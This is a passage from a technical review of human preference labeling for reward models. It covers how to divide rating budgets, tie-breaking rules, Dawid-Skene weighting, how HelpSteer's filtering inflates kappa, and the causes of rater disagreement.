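*Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?* (2023) studied people drawing boxes around objects in images and found that repeated labels were worth their cost only with training methods that model the individual annotators. A developer who buys three ratings and keeps only the majority vote may therefore be discarding information they paid for.

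#### The missing test on reward models

None of these experiments used a reward model, so their results may not carry over to reward modeling. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, argue that mistakes in preference data are more common on complex or ambiguous prompts, which produce more disagreement. They also warn that reward models tend to memorize wrong labels. If they are right, the (2q - 1)² rule overstates the value of single labels.

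Pan and colleagues estimated how many labels in well-known datasets are suspect, using software that flags labels that conflict with a model's predictions. It flagged 3.6 percent of HelpSteer and 39 percent of HH-RLHF. The second figure is hard to accept as an error rate, because Anthropic's researchers matched their crowdworkers about 63 percent of the time. If 39 percent of the labels were wrong, the researchers would have had to be essentially always right to match that often. Pan and colleagues treat each response as a separate example, so the software may have flagged some chosen responses because they were poor, even though the rejected ones were worse.

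No public study seems to have directly tested whether a reward model benefits more from extra raters or extra comparisons when the total number of ratings is fixed, though existing data would allow it. MultiPref has four ratings for each of 10,461 comparisons. A researcher could train one reward model on a single rating of every comparison, train another on all four ratings of about 2,600 comparisons, and test both on comparisons that neither had seen. Each model would train on about 10,500 ratings. Repeating the experiment with different random samples would show whether any difference between the models was larger than expected by chance.

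### Ranking models with single ratings

The case for single ratings is stronger when the goal is to find the better of two classifiers. Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove in *Don't Label Twice* that a fixed budget is then best spent on collecting one label for each of as many examples as possible. A reward model that picks the better of two responses is such a classifier. The proof relies on Cramér's theorem, which describes how quickly the chance of a misleading average shrinks as a sample grows.

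A label helps to compare two reward models only when they pick different responses. Suppose model A is right in 60 percent of its disagreements with model B, and each rater is right 84 percent of the time. With one rating on each of 300 disagreements, A matches more labels than B about 99 percent of the time. With three ratings on each of 100 disagreements, A matches more of the majority labels about 96 percent of the time.

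One rating per comparison is enough to show which model is better, but wrong labels distort each model's score. A developer who knows q can correct for this, and can estimate q by having two or more raters judge a small shared subset. The correction assumes that mistakes are independent, so it fails if raters share a bias toward confident prose and one of the models tends to write that way.

#### Google's translation study

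Google researchers tested the same choice on real ratings in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*. Professional translators marked the errors in translations of 181 documents from English into German, by 15 systems, and Chinese, by 13 systems. Three raters judged every translation. The researchers then drew subsets of these ratings to simulate smaller studies.

The measure was how often a repeated study would support the first one. A pair of studies counted as a success only if every significant difference between systems in the first study pointed the same way in the second. By this standard, collecting one rating per document consistently worked better than collecting two ratings each for half as many documents, in both languages.

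The budget formula explains why. Translation systems do well on some documents and badly on others, so the variance between documents is large. The researchers could pair documents with only one or two raters. All the raters were experts who knew the task well, and the researchers warn that the result may not hold for less experienced raters.

The same data show that agreement on single items is a poor guide to agreement on the final ranking. The average correlation between two raters' rankings of the systems on a single document was 0.40 for German and 0.29 for Chinese. When the researchers combined all the documents that two raters shared, the correlation rose to 0.69 for German and 0.85 for Chinese, reversing the order of the two languages.

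Having the same rater judge every system's translation of a document helped more than any change in the number of raters, because a strict rater then lowered all the scores equally. For German, this roughly doubled stability compared with assigning translations at random. Two-way comparisons of responses already have this advantage, because each rater sees both responses.

### Tests that need many ratings per item

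Some tests measure how closely a model predicts the range of human opinion, and several studies recommend far more ratings for these tests. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, studied ratings of toxic comments and offensive tweets. No dataset had enough ratings per item for their purpose, so they fitted statistical distributions to the real ratings and simulated up to several hundred per item. They also simulated two models, one producing responses from the same distribution as people and the other from a slightly distorted version. They wanted to find out how much data it would take to tell the two models apart.

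Whether it was better to add raters or items depended on the metric. Adding ratings per item worked better when the metric was the average distance between a model's mean response and the human mean. With 1,000 items, this metric needed at least 25 raters per item. Adding items worked better when the metric was the number of items on which one model came closer to the human mean.

Homan and colleagues explain the difference with an example in which one model's error on an item is 0.10 and the other's is 0.12. If new raters change the first error to 0.11, the average distance changes, but the first model still wins that item. Extra ratings therefore remove noise that has little effect on the count of wins. A preference test that counts which model won more comparisons is similar, so this study gives little reason to collect 25 ratings for such a test.

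The simulation also overstates the value of extra ratings, because each model produces as many responses per item as there are human raters. Part of the benefit of going from 5 to 25 raters per item comes from averaging out the models' own randomness. A developer can get that part by running the model more often, which costs far less than hiring raters.

#### When the same raters judge many items

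Homan and colleagues treated every rating as if it came from a new person. In practice one person rates many items, and someone strict about the first will probably be strict about the hundredth. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, accounted for this by resampling real raters along with their ratings. In one of their datasets, DICES, 123 raters each judged the safety of all 350 chatbot conversations.

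The clearest result came with more ratings per item when the simulation reused raters across items. For average distance on DICES, the number was 40 when the simulation drew different raters for each conversation and 100 when it kept the same raters throughout. On a set of toxic comments, where each group of raters had judged a batch of 20, the number rose from 9 to 20.

For accuracy, which compares a model's most common answer with the raters' most common answer, one rating per toxic comment was best whether or not the analysis accounted for raters judging many items. But accounting for this raised the total number of ratings needed for a significant result from 500 to 2,500. Ignoring it can therefore make a test look much more conclusive than it is, even when one rating per item is still best.

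These exact numbers are somewhat uncertain. Above ten ratings, Pandita and colleagues tested only 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, so the jump from 40 to 100 is a rough estimate. Each toxic comment had ratings from only five people, so drawing 20 ratings adds no new opinions. When the researchers cut DICES to five raters, its results became more like those for the toxic comments, which suggests that some of the difference between the datasets comes from the number of raters available.

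The best result for DICES used 1,000 ratings in total, so 100 ratings per conversation would cover only ten conversations. Ten conversations can be enough to distinguish the simulated models because the researchers made one model worse by changing 30 percent of its responses at random, so it was about equally bad on every conversation. Real models tend to differ on some prompts and not on others, as the translation systems did. The simulation therefore keeps the budget formula's variance between items artificially low, which raises the recommended number of ratings per item.

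### The number of people in the pool

"How many raters" can also refer to the whole project rather than to each comparison. A developer could divide 10,000 comparisons among three people or among 300, with one rating per comparison either way. Each person's tastes would influence the result much more if there were only three raters.

If individual raters' average preference for one model varies with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, this variation alone gives the average of three raters an error of about 2.9 points. The error falls to about 1.1 points with 20 raters who do equal shares of the work, and to 0.4 with 200. Chance variation across 10,000 comparisons adds only about half a point, so going from three raters to 20 would help more than any number of extra comparisons.

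In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, Anand, Sankar and colleagues (2026) measured how many raters it takes to rank text-to-speech systems. More than 1,900 native speakers of ten Indian languages made over 120,000 comparisons between recordings from seven systems. The researchers then drew smaller groups of raters and checked how closely their rankings matched the ranking from all raters, aiming for a rank correlation of at least 0.95.

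About 100 raters were enough to rank all seven systems, but ranking five systems took about 200 because the correlation target is stricter for a shorter list. Swapping two neighbors in a ranking of five lowers the correlation to 0.90, which misses the target, while the same swap in a ranking of seven lowers it only to 0.96.

With 200 raters, a stable ranking of five or seven systems took about 1,000 different sentences, and a stable ranking of three took about 500. The smaller samples were part of the full dataset, so they match it somewhat better than a new study would.

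Scores can be imprecise even when the order of the systems is stable. With 200 raters and five systems, the 95 percent intervals around the scores were about 17 points wide on average. In the full results, the second- and third-place systems were only 5 points apart, and Anand and colleagues treat them as tied. A developer comparing two versions of the same model will often see a gap of that size, and would need far more ratings than someone who only wants to separate good systems from bad ones.

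## Majority votes, tie-breaking reviews and removed ratings

A developer who has paid for several ratings of a comparison usually needs a single label. When the raters disagree, the developer can record the majority choice, give more weight to raters who seem reliable, ask another person, let a reviewer decide after seeing the earlier ratings, have the raters discuss the case, or drop the comparison. Some of these methods produce the same labels but cost different amounts, and some raise the published agreement figure without improving the labels.

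### Asking a third rater only after a split

When three raters compare two responses, the third rater's choice decides the majority only if the first two disagree. A developer who asks for a third rating only after a split therefore gets the same label on every comparison as one who always asks for three.

At 73 percent raw agreement, two raters split on 27 percent of comparisons, so asking a third rater only when they split takes an average of 2.27 ratings per comparison instead of 3. A developer who wants the majority of five can save even more ratings by stopping as soon as one response has three votes. That takes about 3.5 ratings on average if every comparison is equally hard and each rater is right 84 percent of the time.

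This saving makes repeated ratings more worthwhile than they appeared in the previous section. By the rough rule given there, 3,000 ratings of this quality are equivalent to about 1,387 perfect labels if each one goes to a new comparison, and 744 if the developer always collects three per comparison. If the developer collects a third rating only when the first two disagree, the same 3,000 ratings produce about 1,320 labels, equivalent to about 980 perfect ones. Single ratings are still better when new comparisons cost nothing to prepare, but repeated ratings become better once preparing a comparison costs more than 1.1 times as much as a rating, rather than 2.3 times.

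The procedure does distort agreement statistics, because the extra ratings go only to comparisons on which people have already disagreed. On each of these, the third rater matches exactly one of the other two, so one pair in three agrees. Depending on how the analyst handles the extra ratings, the same raters can appear to agree more or less than they do:

| Calculation | Agreement |
|---|---|
| First two ratings of each comparison | 73% |
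| All ratings, with each comparison counting equally | 82% |
| All ratings, with each pair of raters counting equally | 65% |
| All ratings, weighted as in Krippendorff's alpha | 76% |

Only the 73 percent figure measures how often two people agree. Krippendorff's alpha accepts missing ratings, but it can't correct for third ratings that are missing because the first two raters agreed, so the analyst should compute agreement from only the first two ratings. Reporting that at least two raters agreed on every comparison is uninformative, because with two options and a tie-breaker, at least two always will.

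### Ties and even splits

These results hold for two options and a simple majority. If raters can also declare a tie, three people may give three different answers, and some rules for combining ties allow a third rating to overturn two that agree. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026), which had people compare simulated questions from judges, used such a rule. A tie plus a vote for one model counts as a vote for that model, and votes for different models count as a tie. If two raters declare a tie and a third prefers model A, the label is A, whereas a developer who stopped after two ratings would have recorded a tie. Two votes for A and one for B become a tie.

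Averaging grades causes the same problem. If two people slightly prefer Response 2 (+1 each) and a third strongly prefers Response 1 (-3), the average is -0.33, which rounds to 0, a tie. A developer who stopped after the first two ratings would have recorded a win for Response 2.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median tie rate of 11.4 percent among pairs of models with many votes on Chatbot Arena (now called Arena). A tenth of the pairs had tie rates above 22.9 percent, and ties were most frequent when the two models were close. Dropping ties therefore makes a close contest look more decisive. For model pairs near the bottom tenth by winning margin, the study estimated that detecting the difference 90 percent of the time would take 186 judgments if ties are dropped and 300 if each tie counts as half a vote for each side.

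Raters can split equally when their number is even, whether or not they have a tie option. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) derived one label from MultiPref's two specialists and another from its two crowdworkers to see how often the groups differed. The two specialists gave different answers on 50.1 percent of comparisons, so about half of the specialist labels depended on the rule for settling splits. Jha tried several rules on the same votes.

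| Rule for a split pair of raters | The groups' labels differ | The groups pick opposite winners |
|---|---|---|
| Record a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% |
| Prefer B, then a tie, then A | 36.6% | 9.4% |
| Prefer A, then a tie, then B | 49.8% | 16.8% |
| Prefer A, then B, then a tie | 44.9% | 29.8% |
| Leave the comparison out unless both pairs agree | 23.6% | 9.2% |

A tie-breaking rule that always favours A creates conflicts that aren't in the votes. If the specialists split between A and B while both crowdworkers choose B, the specialists' label becomes A, and the two groups appear to prefer opposite responses. Leaving out comparisons with tied votes avoids this, but only 2,885 of the 10,461 comparisons remain, and these are easier than average.

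The choice of rule affected the ranking of the six models much less. Four of the five rules produced the same ranking from either group's labels, while "A, then a tie, then B" put four models in different places. A developer who looks only at rankings can miss a bad rule because rankings average over thousands of comparisons, but the rule can still affect a reward model, which trains on each label separately.

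Collecting more ratings makes ties rarer but doesn't eliminate them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) examined 3,000 items from a dataset with 100 human ratings per item and found 28 on which two answers had tied for first place. The dataset's code had given the win to whichever answer was stored first, and this rule was undocumented. A developer could instead side with the more confident rater, but in *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of GPT-4 in Annotating Emotion Appraisal Ratings* (2025), this mostly gave larger errors than choosing at random, both for human readers and for GPT-4. Recording a tie is the most honest choice when the data format allows it, and a recorded random draw is better than always favoring the same position.

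### Reviewers who see the earlier ratings

A third rater who doesn't know how the others voted supplies independent evidence. An adjudicator sees the two conflicting choices and often reads the raters' reasons. This can make the adjudicator more accurate, because a written reason may point to an error that is easy to miss, but it can also bias the adjudicator toward whoever rated first or wrote more confidently.

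The table shows how each possibility would affect the labels, assuming that each comparison has one right answer and that the first two raters are each right 84 percent of the time, independently of each other. Those two raters would then disagree on 27 percent of comparisons.

| How the developer settles splits | Right on split comparisons | Right overall |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 50% | 84% |
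| Ask a reviewer who copies the first rating half the time | 67% | 89% |
| Ask an independent third rater | 84% | 93% |
| Ask a careful adjudicator | 95% | 96% |

If a coin toss settles disagreements, the labels are no more accurate than one rater's. A careful adjudicator brings accuracy close to the 97 percent that a majority of five would reach. Even a perfect adjudicator couldn't exceed 97.4 percent, because both raters make the same mistake on 2.6 percent of comparisons and nobody reviews those. That share would be higher if the raters had a common bias, such as a liking for confident prose. A developer can look for such mistakes by also sending the adjudicator a random sample of comparisons on which the raters agreed, without identifying them.

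The first HelpSteer dataset relied entirely on review. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes about 200 raters, whose scores each went through at least two human reviews and some automated checks. Reviewers can catch careless work, but their approval shows only that a score looked acceptable. That is a weaker test of agreement than having a second rater give the same score without seeing the first.

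Discussion has a similar weakness. OpenAI's researchers reached 95 percent agreement after talking comparisons over, but some may have deferred to their colleagues, as well as correcting their own misreadings. One way to tell is to see whether people who missed the discussion give the same ratings.

In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) scored 4,134 responses from 0 to 3 on three qualities for a benchmark of advice that comforts users without helping them. They discussed any pair of scores that differed by two points or more. They warn that coauthors who wrote the scoring rules together agree "almost by construction", so they also hired two outsiders to score 191 of the responses. On the benchmark's main quality, the outsiders' weighted kappa with each other was 0.79, compared with 0.82 for the coauthors on the same responses. Having written the rules therefore did little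 to raise the coauthors' agreement in this sample, and the outsiders' scores put the groups of models in nearly the same order.

It isn't known whether adjudication produces better preference labels than a plain majority vote, and a search found no studies that compare the two on preference data. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) comes closest. For a subset of benchmark items, a person chose the label, a language model rated the same item, and a human adjudicator decided wherever the two differed. On JudgeBench, a set of questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, GPT-6 led JEV, an automatic judge, by 14.6 points on the original labels and by 16.0 on the adjudicated ones. This result doesn't show whether adjudication is better than a majority vote, because JudgeBench's original labels come from checking answers, not from counting votes.

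### Weighting raters by estimated reliability

A majority vote counts everyone equally. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate how reliable each rater is and what the right labels are at the same time, without an answer key. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply it to preference data with three possible answers (A, B or a tie). The method works as follows:

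1. Guess the right label for each comparison, usually by majority vote.
2. For each rater, work out how often they answer A, B or tie when the right label is A, and do the same for the other two labels. This gives every rater a small table of error rates.
3. For each comparison, use these tables to calculate how probable each label is, given who voted for what.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, counting each possible label in proportion to its probability, until the numbers stop changing.

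In step 3, the score for label A is the share of all comparisons whose correct label is A, multiplied by each rater's probability of voting as they did if A is correct. Dividing this score by the sum of the scores for all labels gives the probability that A is correct.

A simplified example shows how the method can overrule a majority. Suppose three raters judge the same 100 comparisons with no ties, A and B are right equally often, and each rater has a single accuracy rate instead of a full table. All three agree on 60 comparisons. Rater 1 is outvoted on 5, rater 2 on 10 and rater 3 on 25. If the majority is always right, their accuracies are 95, 90 and 75 percent.

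On the five comparisons where rater 1 disagrees with both other raters, the score is 0.05 × 0.90 × 0.75 = 0.034 for the majority being right and 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.024 for rater 1 being right. The majority therefore has a 0.034/(0.034 + 0.024) = 59 percent chance of being right. This doubt slightly raises rater 1's estimated accuracy and lowers the others', and the majority's chance falls to 51 and then 47 percent in the next two rounds. The estimated accuracies settle at 98, 86 and 71 percent.

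| Votes | Comparisons | Chance that the majority is right, first round | Chance that the majority is right, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 60 | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Rater 1 alone | 5 | 59% | 21% |
| Rater 2 alone | 10 | 86% | 96% |
| Rater 3 alone | 25 | 98% | 99% |

The method changes five labels in favour of rater 1 only because rater 1 agrees more with each of the other raters than they do with each other. This is good evidence of skill if raters make independent mistakes, but a shared bias could produce the same pattern, for example if raters 1 and 2 both reward long answers. A rater with unusual but consistent tastes would get a low reliability score because they would agree less with the others.

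Reliability estimates also need plenty of ratings from each person. In MultiPref, the average reliability was 0.65, and Huang and colleagues found that most of the raters who scored below 0.4 had judged very few comparisons. Someone who happens to get mostly ambiguous comparisons will also disagree with other raters more often and look less reliable. Huang and colleagues say the method won't unfairly penalize such a rater, but in their equations the chance of an error depends only on the rater and the right label, not on how hard the comparison is.

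The reweighting often makes little difference. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* combined the verdicts of nine language models, and on RewardBench the majority vote and Dawid-Skene were both right 92.7 percent of the time. On three tests of reasoning about short texts, Dawid-Skene did between 1.3 points worse and 0.8 points better than the majority vote. The nine models tended to make the same mistakes, which breaks the method's main assumption that raters err independently. The method might therefore help more with ratings from a varied group of people.

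### How NVIDIA filtered the HelpSteer datasets

For HelpSteer2, three raters first scored each response. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points on a five-point scale, the vendor, Scale AI, recruited two more. Wang and colleagues report an average of 3.41 raters per response, so about a fifth of responses must have had five raters. The vendor kept only the three ratings that agreed most. It also had at least two people review each rating, and it removed the work of raters whom it didn't trust or who consistently disagreed with others.

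NVIDIA then dropped a pair of responses if the helpfulness scores for either one still differed by more than 2 points, which removed about 10 percent of the samples. Altogether, the vendor and the researchers excluded about half of all the ratings they had collected. Weighted kappa rose at each stage:

| Quality | Correlation with helpfulness | Initial collection | After improvements | After dropping wide splits |
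|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1 | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 |
| Correctness | 0.94 | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 |
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 |
| Complexity | 0.18 | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 |
| Verbosity | 0.06 | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 |

For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues applied the same two-point limit to direct comparisons, using the three closest of up to five ratings. They also removed every comparison that any rater had marked "neither response is valid". They report a weighted kappa of 0.890 for the finished dataset, ranging from 0.857 for the multilingual part to 0.897 for code, and interpret this as strong reliability.

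#### Five coin flips

A kappa calculated after this kind of filtering doesn't measure how well raters agree. Suppose five people each choose between two responses by tossing a coin, without reading either one. At least three of their votes will always match. If the developer keeps three matching votes for each comparison and discards the rest, every comparison in the dataset is unanimous. Raw agreement rises from 50 to 100 percent, and kappa rises from 0 to 1.

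The effect is nearly as strong on HelpSteer3's scale, which has three grades on each side and no middle. If five people pick grades at random, at least three land on the same side, and three grades on one side never span more than two points, so the developer drops no comparisons. The three closest of these random ratings have a weighted kappa of about 0.89, almost the same as the published figure. With only three random ratings per comparison, 28 percent of comparisons would meet the two-point limit, and their kappa would be 0.83.

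Reward models trained on HelpSteer3 scored 82.4 percent on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better response, so NVIDIA's raters can't have been answering at random. But random ratings can also produce a kappa of 0.890, so that figure isn't evidence of how much the raters agreed. The only published figure for HelpSteer2 with the dropped comparisons put back is the 0.389 that Zhang and colleagues calculated.

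#### Real improvements

Some of the increase in agreement in HelpSteer2 was probably genuine. During collection, Wang and colleagues and the vendor clarified how the guidelines applied to awkward cases, such as whether to consider earlier turns of the conversation when rating coherence and how to score helpfulness when the instructions were unclear. Clearer guidelines can make raters agree more before anyone removes a rating.

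Comparing the five qualities gives a rough way to separate the effect of the filtering from that of clearer guidelines and removing careless raters. NVIDIA's final cut used only the helpfulness scores. It raised the kappa for helpfulness by 0.085 but the kappa for verbosity by only 0.012, as expected when the two are almost uncorrelated. The earlier improvements raised the kappa for verbosity by 0.194. If the vendor chose the three closest ratings by their helpfulness scores, that choice should also have had little effect on the kappa for verbosity, so most of the 0.194 would have come from the clearer guidelines and the removal of careless raters. If the vendor looked for agreement on all five qualities, the filtering could explain more of it.

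The same reasoning is less useful for helpfulness itself. The rise from 0.465 to 0.706 combines the effects of better instructions, removing some raters and selecting matching ratings, and the published figures don't show how much each contributed. The further rise to 0.791 came from dropping comparisons. If three people scored helpfulness at random, the two-point limit alone would raise their kappa from 0 to 0.50.

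A developer could measure the real agreement in a finished dataset by sending a random sample of its comparisons to two new raters and keeping all their answers. This would show how well people agree on the comparisons that remain, but not on those the developer removed.

#### The case for filtering

The filtering can be reasonable even though the kappa is misleading. Wang and colleagues describe the two-point limit as a compromise between keeping data and reducing noise. Dropping outliers also protects the average from a single careless rating. If three people score a response 4, 4 and 0, the average is 2.7. If two more people then score it 4 and 3, keeping the three closest ratings gives a label of 4.

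The procedure can't distinguish a correct dissenting rating from a mistaken one. A specialist who notices a subtle error in a fluent answer may be the only rater to give it a low score, and the filter removes that rating first. HelpSteer3 reduces this risk by using specialists for code and science, although they can still outvote the one who spotted the problem.

### What contested comparisons do to trained models

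Few studies have tested whether models learn better when the developer removes contested comparisons. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used OpenAI's summary comparisons, some of which many people had rated. On one pair, 22 people had split 11 to 11, and on another all 22 had chosen the same summary. Gooding and Mansoor built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a spread of agreement levels, and one selected at random. They trained a reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other comparisons.

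The model trained on the spread was the most accurate, and the one trained on the lowest agreement was clearly the worst. That isn't surprising, because the label for an 11 to 11 split is arbitrary. Gooding and Mansoor suggest that the highest-agreement set didn't come first because people agree most when one summary is obviously better, and a reward model learns only superficial lessons from such pairs.

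They also checked how well each reward model's scores matched expert ratings of other summaries. In the table, a value of 1 means the same ranking as the experts and 0 means no relationship.

| Training comparisons | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | -0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Spread of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
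| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The spread set produced the best match on coherence and relevance but did poorly on factual consistency, where the highest-agreement set was best. A developer who cares most about facts might therefore prefer comparisons on which raters agree. The random set came first or second on every quality, so doing no selection also worked fairly well. However, all the sets were the same size, whereas a developer who drops contested comparisons is left with less data.

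#### Majority labels or every rating

Zhang and colleagues trained one reward model on majority labels and another on every rating as a separate example, using the same comparisons for both. They then measured how often each model agreed with individual raters on 500 new comparisons. On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels agreed 66.3 percent of the time, and the one trained on separate ratings agreed 64.8 percent of the time. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 68.3 and 67.8 percent. These gaps are too small to distinguish from chance with 500 test comparisons.

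The choice of labels had a clearer effect on the reward model's confidence. On MultiPref comparisons where nobody rejected the majority's choice, the model trained on majority labels gave its preferred response an average probability of 79 percent, against 67 percent for the model trained on every rating. Even on comparisons that most raters had called a tie, the model trained on majority labels was more confident, at 66 percent against 58 percent.

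#### Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization

Huang and colleagues combined both ideas in Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO). It uses Dawid-Skene to choose the labels, drops comparisons whose most probable label is a tie, and gives the rest more weight when reliable raters agree. With four equally reliable raters, a unanimous vote gets a weight of about 0.88, a 3 to 1 vote gets 0.59, and an even split gets 0.50. An evenly split comparison therefore still counts for more than half as much as a unanimous one.

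RGPO was tested with three methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO). Two base models, two datasets and three performance measures brought the total to 36 results, and RGPO improved 32 of them. The improvement was statistically significant in 15 results, 10 of which involved SimPO, a training method that did very badly on HelpSteer2 without RGPO.

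A breakdown of results for one base model, trained on MultiPref with DPO, shows which part of the method mattered. It compares win rates against older GPT-4 models, with a language model as the judge.

| Labels | Weights | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Equal | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Majority | By agreement | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Dawid-Skene | Equal | 37.5% | 45.4% |
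| Dawid-Skene | By agreement | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Weighting by agreement did not help with majority labels, and most of the gain came from replacing those labels with Dawid-Skene labels. But Dawid-Skene also labeled 29 percent of MultiPref comparisons as ties, compared with 12 percent under majority vote. RGPO drops ties, so the model trained on 7,424 comparisons instead of 9,177. The gain might come from identifying reliable raters or from removing contested comparisons, which a developer could do by counting votes.

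HelpSteer2 gives some reason to suspect the simpler explanation. Its public data don't identify the raters, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of ratings as one person, which reduced about 1,000 raters to six. RGPO still improved most results, although it can't have learned much about any individual rater. If the ratings are listed in the order they arrived, the fourth and fifth positions mostly contain the extra ratings of contested responses. Those positions would then look unreliable because the responses were hard to judge.

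The researchers also tried much harsher weights, which gave an even split a weight of zero and a 3 to 1 vote about 0.19. The result on AlpacaEval 2 was 35.5 percent, no better than ordinary DPO with majority labels. This could mean that a model still learns something from contested comparisons, but the harsher weights also made every training step weaker. Telling these explanations apart would require one version that drops the same number of comparisons by vote count alone, and another that restores the overall strength of training.

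## Disagreement as error, as difference of taste, or as no preference

Outvoting or removing a minority rating improves a label only if the minority was wrong. If the dissenters had different tastes, the label leaves out a real division among raters. If nobody had a preference, the majority arose by chance. A single round of votes is consistent with all three explanations, and the most direct way to tell them apart is to ask the same people again.

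### What a second answer would show

| Explanation | The same rater's second answer | What should change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental mistake | Usually the better response | Closer reading |
| Mistaken belief | The same mistake | Evidence |
| Difference of taste | The same choice | Very little |
| No preference | A match about half the time | Chance, wording or the order of the responses |

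Error has two rows because some mistakes are steady. A rater who misread a response will probably read it correctly next time, but one who wrongly believes that England won Euro 2024 will choose the wrong response again. Repeat consistency therefore separates steady answers from unsteady ones, but it doesn't fully separate taste from error.

It is most useful next to the ordinary agreement between raters. If a rater picks response A with probability p each time, they repeat their choice with probability p² + (1 - p)². Averaged over raters,

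repeat consistency - raw agreement = 2 × (variance of p between raters)

Suppose 60 percent of a large group's votes go to the short answer about necklaces. Two raters then agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 percent of the time, whatever the reason for their disagreement. If every rater has a firm taste, p, a rater's probability of choosing the short answer, is 1 for 60 percent of raters and 0 for the rest. The variance of p across raters is then 0.24, and repeat consistency is 100 percent. If every rater has the same p of 0.6, the variance is 0 and repeat consistency is also 52 percent.

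The same subtraction works for a whole dataset. If raters agree with each other 73 percent of the time and with themselves 90 percent of the time, 10 of the 27 percentage points of disagreement come from raters changing their own answers, and the other 17 come from consistent differences between raters. Those 17 points still include consistent mistakes, and the figure will be too high if raters remember their first answers when asked again.

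### Ten causes of diverging preferences

Zhang and colleagues looked for explanations in the responses. They examined comparisons in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 where raters disagreed and at least one felt strongly. This excludes disagreements in which every preference was slight, where raters were most likely to have had no real preference, so the sample favors the other explanations.

The researchers developed a list of ten causes from 100 contested comparisons in each dataset. One comparison can have several causes.

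| Cause | What differs | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Each response takes the prompt in a different, valid sense | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | The amount of detail or number of examples | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | The style of creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much expertise the response assumes | 10% | 10% |
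| Safety refusal | Whether or how to refuse on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Capability refusal | Whether the model says it can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two refusals | The manner of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | Invented facts, garbled text and other faults | 14% | 24% |

Each column adds up to about 160 percent. Part of the overlap probably comes from refusals, which can count once for their reason and again for the type of comparison.

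Three of the researchers then coded 50 new comparisons from each dataset to check whether they would find the same causes. Kappa for choosing exactly the same set of causes was 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, with partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62. The coders therefore agreed only moderately about why the raters had disagreed. This is enough agreement to show that style often matters, but not to rank the causes precisely. Even with 100 comparisons, a share of 14 percent has a margin of error of about seven points either way.

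### Do these causes rule out mistakes?

The underspecified prompts are the best evidence for Zhang and colleagues' view that most disagreements reflect taste. One user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described itself as a server, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Raters could reasonably prefer either one, so more careful rating would not have resolved the disagreement.

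The argument from style is weaker, because the list has no category for a rater who skimmed the responses or clicked the wrong button. The "Errors" category covers faults in the responses, although a rater who overlooked one also made a mistake. If a rater voted carelessly on a long response and a short one, the coders would probably have attributed the disagreement to verbosity.

The analysis also has no comparison group. Two responses from different models nearly always differ somewhat in length or layout, even when everyone prefers the same one. To show that verbosity divides people, the researchers would need to code unanimous comparisons in the same way. If the responses also differed notably in detail in 38 percent of MultiPref's unanimous comparisons, verbosity would explain none of the disagreement in that dataset.

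Other evidence from MultiPref suggests that simple slips are rare. Its raters also scored the responses on separate criteria. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) used those scores to predict each rater's overall choice. They predicted a winner only if one response was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. Predictions from a rater's own scores were wrong on 0.6 percent of 2,707 comparisons, while predictions from the other raters' average scores were wrong on 28.8 percent.

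This suggests that raters already disagreed when judging the separate criteria, before weighing them against each other. In the small JudgeProfile study, by contrast, raters agreed on 92 percent of single qualities but only 62 percent of overall winners. The two results may be compatible, because the rule used by Pan and colleagues excludes every comparison in which a rater saw a tradeoff, which is where different priorities would matter most.

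The 0.6 percent figure may also make the raters look more consistent than they are. A rater who has already chosen a preferred response can adjust the separate scores to match, and one whose answers fit together today may answer differently next week.

### Training on vote shares

If the minority's votes reflect taste, a developer can keep them by training on every vote as a separate example. Suppose a share s of raters chose response A, and the reward model scores A higher than B by d. The average loss is

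loss = -s × log P - (1 - s) × log(1 - P)

P is the Bradley-Terry probability that a rater prefers A. The slope of this loss as d increases is P - s, so the loss is lowest when P equals s, which means

d = log(s/(1 - s))

For a 3 to 2 vote, this gives 0.41, as in the necklace example. A majority label replaces s with 1. Since P is always below 1, the slope never reaches zero and no finite gap is best.

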